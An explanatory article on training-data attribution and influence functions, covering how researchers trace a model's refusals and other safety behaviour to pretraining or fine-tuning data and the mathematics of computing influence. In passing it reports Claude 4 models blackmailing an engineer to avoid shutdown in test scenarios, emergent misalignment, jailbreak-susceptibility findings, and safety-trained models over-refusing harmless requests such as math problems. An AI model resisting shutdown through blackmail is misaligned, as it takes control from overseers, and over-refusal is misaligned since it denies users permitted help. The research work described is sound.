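# Training-data attribution as evidence for where a model's safety behavior comes from

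## What it means to trace a behavior to training data

Training-data attribution methods score each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to something the model does. The best known, the influence function, is an old statistical tool that researchers have adapted to large language models. Much of the recent interest is in safety behavior, meaning what a model does when harm is at stake, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, deceives a user or accepts being shut down. Evaluators can test only a tiny share of the inputs a widely used model will receive, so it would help them to know where a safe behavior came from as well as how often they have seen it in tests.

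Refusal is the simplest example. A user types "How do I blow up a house?" and the model apologizes, declines and warns that people could get hurt. The model may refuse because its training data contains this request, or one worded almost the same, with a refusal attached. It may instead have learned a broader rule from many examples, roughly that it should not help people cause harm. Or it may have copied a style of answer, giving an apology and a stock refusal whenever words like "blow up" appear in a prompt.

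All three explanations predict the same output for the question about the house, but their predictions differ for "How do I blow up a balloon?" In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary refusals and asked it that question. The model declined to answer and recommended caution in handling balloons.

### Training stages, loss and queries

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with the answers they want, including refusals.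 In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training.

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of a whole model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.25 million prompts, of which about 86,000 (just under 4%) came from three safety datasets. The model scored 64.8 on the team's safety tests after that stage and 65.3 after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 68.8, and then to 83.6 when the team extended the run from 750 steps to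 2,300. The largest recorded gain therefore came during reinforcement learning, and anyone who looked for the origin of the model's safety behavior only in the 86,000 safety prompts would miss it.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, fine-tuning usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

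Here θ stands for the parameters, and each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Each example contributes its own gradient, and an influence function uses these gradients to estimate how much a given behavior would change if an example carried more or less weight.

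To trace a behavior to training data, researchers first need to express it in a form they can measure. They call this the query, which is a prompt and an output, or a set of such pairs, whose origin they want to find. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They took 300 such questions with suitable answers and measured the behavior by the average log-probability of those answers. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied refusal in a small Llama model, using the probability of the words "I can't" as a proxy.

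The choice of query matters a good deal, because an attribution score explains a refusal only as far as the query captures it. That Llama model refused about 63% of harmful prompts. Yet in one of the experiments by Habibi and colleagues, the cutoff that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was a log-probability of about −28, or less than one chance in a trillion. Presumably the model mostly refuses in different words from the query's.

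### Three senses of origin

"This behavior came from that data" can mean that the data resembles the output, that the behavior depends on the data, or that the behavior arose at a certain stage of training. People easily confuse these meanings, and each requires different evidence.

Resemblance is the easiest to show, since a keyword search is often enough. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a closely related distinction between corroborative and contributive sources. A corroborative source supports what the model wrote, but need not have been in the training data. For example, any astronomy page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers supports that answer. A contributive source is a training text that strongly influenced the model to produce the output, though it may have no visible connection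 with the subject. Worledge and colleagues suggest that when a training text both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it, this could be called memorization.

A behavior depends on training data if it would be absent or weaker without that data. Similar-looking examples can differ widely in how much they affect a behavior. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Some harmful examples caused much more of it than others, and the most influential ones varied from model to model.

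Whether a behavior would have been different also depends on how the training data is changed. Luo and colleagues selected the fine-tuning examples with the most extreme influence scores, then retrained the models with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. When they instead kept the prompts and rewrote the answers, the behavior moved strongly in the intended direction, and further than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. They saw the same contrast for safety refusal. A behavior may therefore depend heavily on the content of certain examples even if deleting them or counting them twice has little effect.

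Language models refuse some harmful requests even before post-training, although many researchers had assumed that refusal comes from post-training. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *base llms refuse too*, reported that three base models, which had only been pretrained, refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for models with pretraining only.

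One possible reason is that ChatGPT transcripts had leaked onto the web and into the pretraining data. But LLaMA 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were blunter and were often statements that it did not understand or was not able to comply. Readers of the post also pointed out that some developers filter their pretraining text for safety or mix instruction data into it. The finding traces part of the behavior to pretraining but does not identify the text responsible.

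Developers now also deliberately add safety material to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections during pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on a base model, before any fine-tuning, from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second variant.

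A case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how all three senses differ. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, whether it was a side effect of other post-training, or whether the model was falling back on pretraining. They now attribute it largely to pretraining. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and included very few situations where the model uses software tools on its own, so the model drew on how AIs behave in its pretraining text, probably including science fiction.

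The evidence for this is indirect. In a related test, misbehavior was more frequent when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, and reinforcement learning did not make it worse. But the new stories might have reduced it even if stories about badly behaved AIs had not increased it, and none of these experiments identifies particular documents.

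How closely training data resembled the test was a poor guide to how much it would change the model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts built like the test scenarios, in which the assistant always passed up the unethical option. The rate of misaligned behavior, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such material. A set of chats in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice did equally well with 3 million tokens, though it looks quite unlike the test. If the team is right, the misaligned behavior originated in an earlier stage of training than any of this fine-tuning.

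### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

A model that refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a benchmark might have memorized the prompts, learned a general rule against helping with harm, or learned to refuse when certain words appear. Memorization is possible because public benchmark prompts sometimes turn up in safety training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had to remove such overlaps before testing their models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

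Kim and Kim show that models with similar scores on one safety benchmark can have learned different behavior. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples, varying only how the answers were written. In one version, each answer opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons; in another, it gave only the reasons. After either kind of training, the model complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. But the model trained with stock refusals answered 39% of harmless questions worded like harmful ones, while the model trained on reasons alone answered 71%. The reasons-only model was also less safe on a second set of harmful requests, complying with 6% compared with 2% for the other model.

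In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests from safety training to remove only the harm. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused about 4% of these harmless versions. Afterwards it refused 71%, even though the training had included harmless requests with helpful answers. The refusal rate dropped to 45% as the researchers reworded the requests to be less and less like the originals, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse partly in response to harmless features of the training requests.

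In another comparison by Xue and colleagues, the model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests on each of three benchmarks after safety training, but it also refused 96% of the grade-school math problems in a standard test set. They detected refusals by keyword, which is crude, but no plausible counting error could explain a refusal rate that high in a model that recognizes harm.

More tests can tell the explanations apart, as these did, but somebody has to think of the right test first, which for the house question requires thinking of balloons.

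Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that would have changed a given output if they had been missing or repeated. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), an early application to large models, argues that if a model stitches its responses together from training text, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. If they share only a theme with it, the model has probably learned something more general. When a model refuses a harmful request, the influential examples might be near-copies of that request, refusals of many differently worded harmful requests, or stock apologies on all sorts of subjects.

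A list of influential training examples is a clue, but it can mislead. Kim and Kim's models learned from the same 256 requests, so a ranking of influential requests might look much the same for the model that refuses requests about balloons and the one that doesn't. The data also doesn't determine everything about a model. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and the prompts that got past the models' refusals differed from one model to another.

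Two separate questions remain. The first is whether researchers can identify the training data that a safety behavior depends on, and not only the data it resembles. The second is whether knowing this helps predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. For example, should a refusal learned from many varied examples of a principle be trusted more on those inputs than one learned from a stock phrase?

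## Influence as the effect of adding or removing one example

The most direct way to find out whether a behavior depends on a training example is to train the model again without it. Suppose a developer removes one refusal from the fine-tuning data and repeats the training, and the model's log-probability of declining a certain request falls from −0.2 to −0.5. The change, −0.3, is the example's leave-one-out influence on that behavior:

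$$\text{LOO}(z) = f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

Here *z* is the training example, and *f* is any measurement of the model, in this case the log-probability of a refusal. The parameters $\hat\theta$ come from training on all the data, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ from training without *z*. A negative value means the example supported the behavior.

Measuring the effect of adding or removing each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect for all of them from a single trained model. Frank Hampel developed them in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) to study how much one observation can change a statistical estimate. For decades statisticians used them mostly on small problems, such as a 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang,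 2017) applied them to modern machine learning.

### From deletion to a derivative

An example is either in the training set or out of it, which leaves nothing to differentiate. The derivation therefore gives the example an adjustable weight. In the simplest account of training, the developer finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over *n* examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

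Now give one example *z* an extra weight ε (epsilon) and find the best parameters again:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

At ε = 0, nothing has changed. Setting ε to 1/*n* has the same effect as adding a second copy of *z*, and setting it to −1/*n* has the same effect as deleting *z*. The influence function is the rate at which the best parameters change with ε at ε = 0.

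At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss *R* with respect to the parameters. It describes the loss's curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The vector −∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the parameters would move to fit *z* better, and multiplying it by the inverse of *H* accounts for how far they would move. They move only a little where the average loss curves steeply, because moving further would quickly worsen the fit to the other examples,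 and much further where it is nearly flat.

The last step is the chain rule, which converts movement of the parameters into a change in the measured behavior:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

∇*f* is the gradient of the behavior with respect to the parameters, and ⊤ transposes it into a row so that the product is a single number. Multiplying that number by −1/*n* estimates the effect of deleting *z*, and multiplying it by 1/*n* estimates the effect of adding a copy.

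Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving a training example more weight, whereas *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of giving it less, which reverses the sign. Measuring the loss on an answer instead of its log-probability also reverses the sign.

The curvature term, the Hessian, matters even in simple models. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. When they included it, many of the 7s were harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less sure of it.

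In another of their experiments, two classifiers both recognized the same picture as a fish rather than a dog, but they depended on their training data in different ways. For one classifier, a training image's influence fell steadily as its pixel-by-pixel distance from the test picture grew. The other was a neural network with only its last layer retrained, and some of the training images that most helped it recognize the fish were pictures of dogs.

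### A worked example

The errors in the formula are easiest to see in a model with one parameter. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the number θ that minimizes the average loss *L* = ½(θ − *z*)² is the mean, 4. The gradient for a data point is θ − *z*, which is −6 for the point 10, and the curvature *H* is 1, so the influence of that point on θ is +6 per unit of weight. Deleting the point changes its weight by −1/4, so the formula predicts that the fit will move by −6/4, or −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the fit actually moves by −2.

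| Change to the data | Predicted change in the fit | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Remove 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Remove 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Add a second 10 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Replace 3 with 11 | +2 | +2 |

The formula predicts a change of −1.5 instead of the actual −2 because it is a linear approximation. The fit actually changes by 6ε/(1 + ε), and the formula uses the tangent line at ε = 0. It ignores that deleting the 10 removes a quarter of the loss's curvature, so the fit moves further than predicted. For a mean of *n* data points, the actual change from deleting one is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the prediction, so the error is negligible with a million points.

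The chain rule adds another straight-line approximation. Suppose the measured behavior is the loss on a new data point whose value is 2. Deleting the 10 lowers this loss from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The formula predicts a change of −3, which would give an impossible loss of −1.

When several examples are removed, adding up their separate predicted effects introduces another error. The predictions for 3 and 10 sum to −1.25, but removing both changes the fit by −2.5. Better predictions for single examples would not fix this, since even the exact changes, +0.33 and −2, sum to only −1.67. The effect of removing the 3 depends on what else is in the data. With the 10 present, it raises the fit from 4 to 4.33, but with the 10 already removed, it lowers the fit from 2 to 1.5.

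This could be a serious problem for safety behavior, because post-training data often contains many similar refusals. If 50 near-copies all train a model to decline the same request, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, while deleting all 50 could remove the behavior. Adding up the 50 individual influences would then badly understate the group's effect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this tendency to miss group effects as a reason to question leave-one-out influence even when researchers can compute it exactly.

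The last row of the table concerns rewriting an example. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of replacing *z* with a new version *z*′ by subtracting one influence from the other:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\right)$$

In the worked example this is exact, because the number of data points, and therefore the curvature, stays the same. Deleting the point 3 had very little effect on the fit, but replacing it with 11 moves the fit by 2. An example that a model already fits well has a small gradient, so deleting it should do little, but a rewritten answer to which the model assigns low probability can have a large gradient. This may partly explain why Luo and colleagues could change refusal by rewriting influential examples but not reliably by deleting or repeating them.

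### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires the trained parameters to be at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. This holds for the mean and some other simple models, but usually not for large neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression, a classifier with a single bowl-shaped loss, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

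One reason is that a network with more parameters than the data can pin down has no unique optimum. Many settings fit equally well, often lying along flat valleys in the loss. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so *H* has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Retraining from a fresh start may also end in a different valley for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Influence functions do not require a loss with a single minimum, contrary to a common misconception. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strict local minimum is enough. The formula then describes how that particular minimum moves, but a point on the floor of a flat valley is not a strict minimum.

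Developers also stop training before it has converged, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Suppose training in the worked example had stopped at 3, while the fit was still rising toward 4. Training to completion without the 10 would give 2, an apparent change of −1. That change combines a rise of 1 from finishing the training with a fall of 2 from deleting the point. The two effects are harder to separate in a real network.

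Finally, if the parameters have not reached a minimum of the loss, the loss may curve downward in some directions. Setting the gradient to zero along such a direction finds a maximum instead of a minimum, so the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ (lambda) to the curvature in every direction. With enough damping, *H* has an inverse again, and directions that were almost flat no longer dominate the result. Koh and Liang tried this on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. Using λ = 0.01, they found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images. They started retraining from the trained parameters, which keeps the new model close to the old one and makes the comparison easier.

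### Tests on larger networks

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a tiny flower-classifying network whose Hessian they could compute exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained the network without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

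The results also depended heavily on the model and the query. For the handwritten-digit image that was hardest for each network, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Within a single small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The estimates were accurate mainly for the highest-scoring training examples and much worse for those further down the ranking.

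On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was itself an unreliable standard here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Deleting a single photograph would probably change the loss far less, so the low correlations do not show how much of the error came from the formula.

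Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that most of the mismatch comes from comparing the formula with the wrong thing. They traced it to five differences between influence estimates and retraining:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and ordinary retraining has no such restraint.
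- Retraining to convergence also finishes any training that was incomplete.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Computing the inverse of the curvature for a large network requires approximations.

They measured each difference in networks that included image classifiers and a two-layer language model. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch, and unfinished training contributed the most in the language model. The errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse were usually at least ten times smaller, although the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once.

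The figures below, from Bae and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits, show how much the choice of standard matters. Each is the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under one of three standards. The last standard, the proximal Bregman response, is a more local quantity that they proposed.

| Network | Retraining from fresh parameters | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
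|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure is based on only 20 deletions, so the scattered values in the two retraining columns may be mostly noise. The team also deleted examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang deleted those with the highest scores, where the estimates tend to be best. That probably explains some of the difference between these results and the earlier 0.86. The agreement in the last column is strong for all five networks, though for LeNet it drops to 0.52 when measured by rank correlation.

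### The proximal Bregman response

The proximal Bregman response describes how an already trained model would change if one example gained or lost a little weight while everything else stayed as close as possible to where it was. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the point where training stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's output on input $x_i$. The response is the solution to

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

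The sum over the training data penalizes changes in the model's predictions. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a new output *u* has moved from the old output *v*:

$$D_i(u,v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla \ell_i(v)^\top (u-v)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i* as a function of the output. The divergence is the height of the loss curve at *u* above its tangent line at *v*. For the loss ½(*u* − *y*)², the divergence is ½(*u* − *v*)², which does not depend on the original label *y*. For the losses used in language models, using the divergence has the same effect as training on the old model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens.

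The middle term, ε*L*(*z*, θ), changes the weight of the chosen example. A positive ε makes the model fit the example better, and ε = −1/*n* pushes the model to fit it less well. The last term penalizes the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones, and its λ is the same number used in damping.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in its account of the method, neither penalty can be negative and both are zero at the trained parameters. With ε = 0, the trained parameters are therefore the solution even if training stopped early, and the derivation from earlier in this section works again. It gives

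$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

*I* is the identity matrix, and *G* is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, *G* has no negative curvature, so the inverse exists for any positive λ. Researchers had already used this damped formula as a practical substitute for the original. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for the proximal Bregman response rather than an approximate influence for retraining. The damped matrix is still too large to invert directly for a language model, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC.

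The scores depend on λ. In the worked example, where the curvature is 1, setting λ to 1 halves the predicted effect of deleting the 10, from −1.5 to −0.75. With a single parameter, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of examples stays the same. The ranking can change when there are many parameters, because λ shrinks movement more in directions with low curvature. If λ is 0.01, movement shrinks by a factor of 11 in a direction with curvature 0.001 but hardly at all in one with curvature 10.

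Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples. That seems fair for mislabeled examples, since any score that reliably finds them will do. The argument is less convincing for the origin of a behavior, which depends on what the model would have learned from different data. The proximal Bregman response starts from the finished model and penalizes large departures from it, so it cannot show how training might have gone differently.

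In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) or a wholesale reorganization of how a model represents its inputs. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response but did not examine how well that response captures what happens in training.

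Suppose a few hundred varied refusals early in fine-tuning taught a model a general rule against helping with harm, and thousands of later refusals were merely consistent with it. A model trained without the early examples might never have learned the rule. But those examples could still receive low scores, because the rule is already in place in the finished model and the later refusals help maintain it.

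### Random seeds and distributional influence

Retraining is also complicated by the randomness of training. A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data with different seeds can produce noticeably different models, so the difference between a run with an example and a run without it includes this noise.

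The order of the training data can greatly change an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of the first two images from one class. One of these images had a high influence score when it appeared early and a much lower one when it appeared later. Three widely used attribution methods, including influence functions, identified inconsistent sets of influential examples across random seeds.

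Averaging over many training runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose deleting an example lowers the average log-probability of a refusal by 0.01, and that log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect, a researcher would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without, which is infeasible for a large language model.

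Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that attribution methods cannot predict the effect of deleting one example. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and compared actual deletions with predictions from unrolled differentiation, a method related to influence functions that takes more compute because it follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. The correlation with individual retrained models was close to zero because the real effect was too small to see in any single run, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

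They propose defining influence by comparing whole distributions of outcomes. Imagine training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ many times with different seeds and recording the measured behavior *f* each time. Call the resulting distribution $P_{\mathcal{D}}$, and let $P_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z}$ be the distribution without example *z*. Distributional influence is the difference between them:

$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_{\mathcal{D}},\, P_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z}\big)$$

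The researcher chooses Δ to suit the purpose. The difference in means gives leave-one-out influence averaged over seeds. The difference in variance shows whether the example makes the behavior more or less consistent from run to run. Δ can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other, so it responds to changes in both average and spread.

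Ranking training data by its effect on the mean prediction can give quite different results from ranking it by its effect on the variance. In a simple curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between training runs. In two larger tests, they ranked random subsets of the training data by influence. Of the top tenth by effect on the mean, only 8% in one test and 11% in the other were also in the top tenth by effect on the variance, about what chance would produce.

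The same paper offers a new reason to expect influence functions to work in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, as training continues with ever smaller steps and settles into a minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it assumes that training runs long enough to settle, and developers rarely train language models for that long. In the team's benchmarks, unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well, but influence functions did not.

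Panda and colleagues instead treat influence as a statistical test. An example is influential to the extent that someone could tell from the measured outcomes whether training included it. They also show that an average effect can hide important differences between examples. Deleting one example might always raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but the first deletion is better for a developer who will train only once, and the second is better for one who will train many models and keep the best.

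The spread in safety behavior across training runs may matter as much as the average, since the models Chang and colleagues trained separately failed on different harmful prompts. Some training examples might barely raise the average refusal rate but still make a given run less likely to produce an unusually unsafe model. Neither a single retraining test nor a score based on the mean would identify these examples.

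## How influence is computed for a language model

The damped influence formula multiplies the gradient of the measured behavior, the inverse of the curvature matrix, and the gradient of a training example's loss. Two parts of this calculation become bottlenecks in a large language model.

One is the curvature matrix. For a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Nobody can store such a matrix, let alone invert it. But researchers don't need the inverse itself. They need only its product with one vector, the gradient of the query:

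$$v_q = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)$$

The score for a training example *z* is then $-v_q^\top \nabla L(z,\theta^s)$. Computing $v_q$ first limits the hard step to one calculation per query and leaves a dot product for each training example.

The other bottleneck is computing a separate gradient for every training example. Grosse and colleagues point out that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and that a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query.

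### LiSSA

Koh and Liang calculated $v_q$ with an iterative method called LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. It starts from the query gradient, $v = \nabla f(\theta^s)$, and updates an estimate *r* again and again:

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0 = v$$

Here $\tilde G$ is the curvature matrix on a random batch of training data, and α is a small positive number. After enough steps, α times *r* is close to $v_q$. The method never writes out $\tilde G$, because it can compute the product of $\tilde G$ and a vector directly, with about as much computation as a gradient takes or somewhat more.

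Suppose a model has one parameter, the curvature plus damping is 2, the query gradient is 1 and α is 0.25. The first four estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the error halves at each step as they approach 2. Multiplying this limit by α gives 0.5, which equals the query gradient divided by the curvature plus damping.

If the curvature plus damping is 0.02, the error shrinks by only 0.5% at each step, and coming within 1% of the answer takes about 920 steps. A larger α would speed this up, but α times the largest curvature in the model must stay below about 1, or the estimates may not converge. The most curved direction therefore limits progress in all the flatter ones. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and it must start again for each new query.

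### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues avoided the repeated solving by building an approximate curvature matrix that is easy to invert. They started from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method developed to speed up training.

To estimate the curvature, researchers run training text through the model, sample a next token from the model's own predictions at each position, and compute the gradient of that token's log-probability. For the usual language-model loss, averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives the Gauss-Newton matrix *G*. Using the true next tokens instead would give a different, less useful matrix.

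The first of K-FAC's two simplifications is to ignore interactions between layers, which splits *G* into one block per layer. Each block is still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries and takes up 64 terabytes.

The other simplification uses the structure of a layer's gradient. For a single token, this gradient is the product of the layer's inputs, *a*, and the gradient with respect to its outputs, written $\mathcal{D}s$. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent and averages them separately:

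$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \mathcal{D}s\,\mathcal{D}s^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}s\,\mathcal{D}s^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In the example layer, *A* is 1,000 by 1,000 and *S* is 4,000 by 4,000. Together they have 17 million entries and take up 68 megabytes instead of 64 terabytes. Inverting the Kronecker product requires only the inverses of the two small matrices. If *V* is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix of the same shape as the weights, then the layer's part of $v_q$ before damping is

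$$S^{-1}\, V A^{-1}$$

The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so this takes roughly a billionth of the work of inverting the full block.

Because K-FAC averages inputs and output gradients separately, it loses information about whether they are large on the same tokens. Suppose that, in some direction, the squared input and the squared output gradient each average 1 over all tokens. If both equal 2 on the same half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, their product averages 2. If they equal 2 on opposite halves, their product averages 0. K-FAC assigns a curvature of 1 in both cases.

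EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) fixes this error. The eigenvectors of *A* and *S* together give 4 million directions in the example layer, one for each weight. K-FAC calculates the curvature in each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of *A* by an eigenvalue of *S*. EK-FAC instead measures the curvature as the average squared gradient in that direction. This adds 4 million numbers, bringing the total to 21 million, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. But EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, so it is still inaccurate if they are a poor match for the true ones.

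The measurement also helps with a problem specific to text. A training sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the curvature is 512 times that of one token if those gradients are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may be close to the first case and those related to a text's topic closer to the second. They fitted *A* and *S* as though tokens were independent, then measured the curvature in each direction using the gradients of whole sequences.

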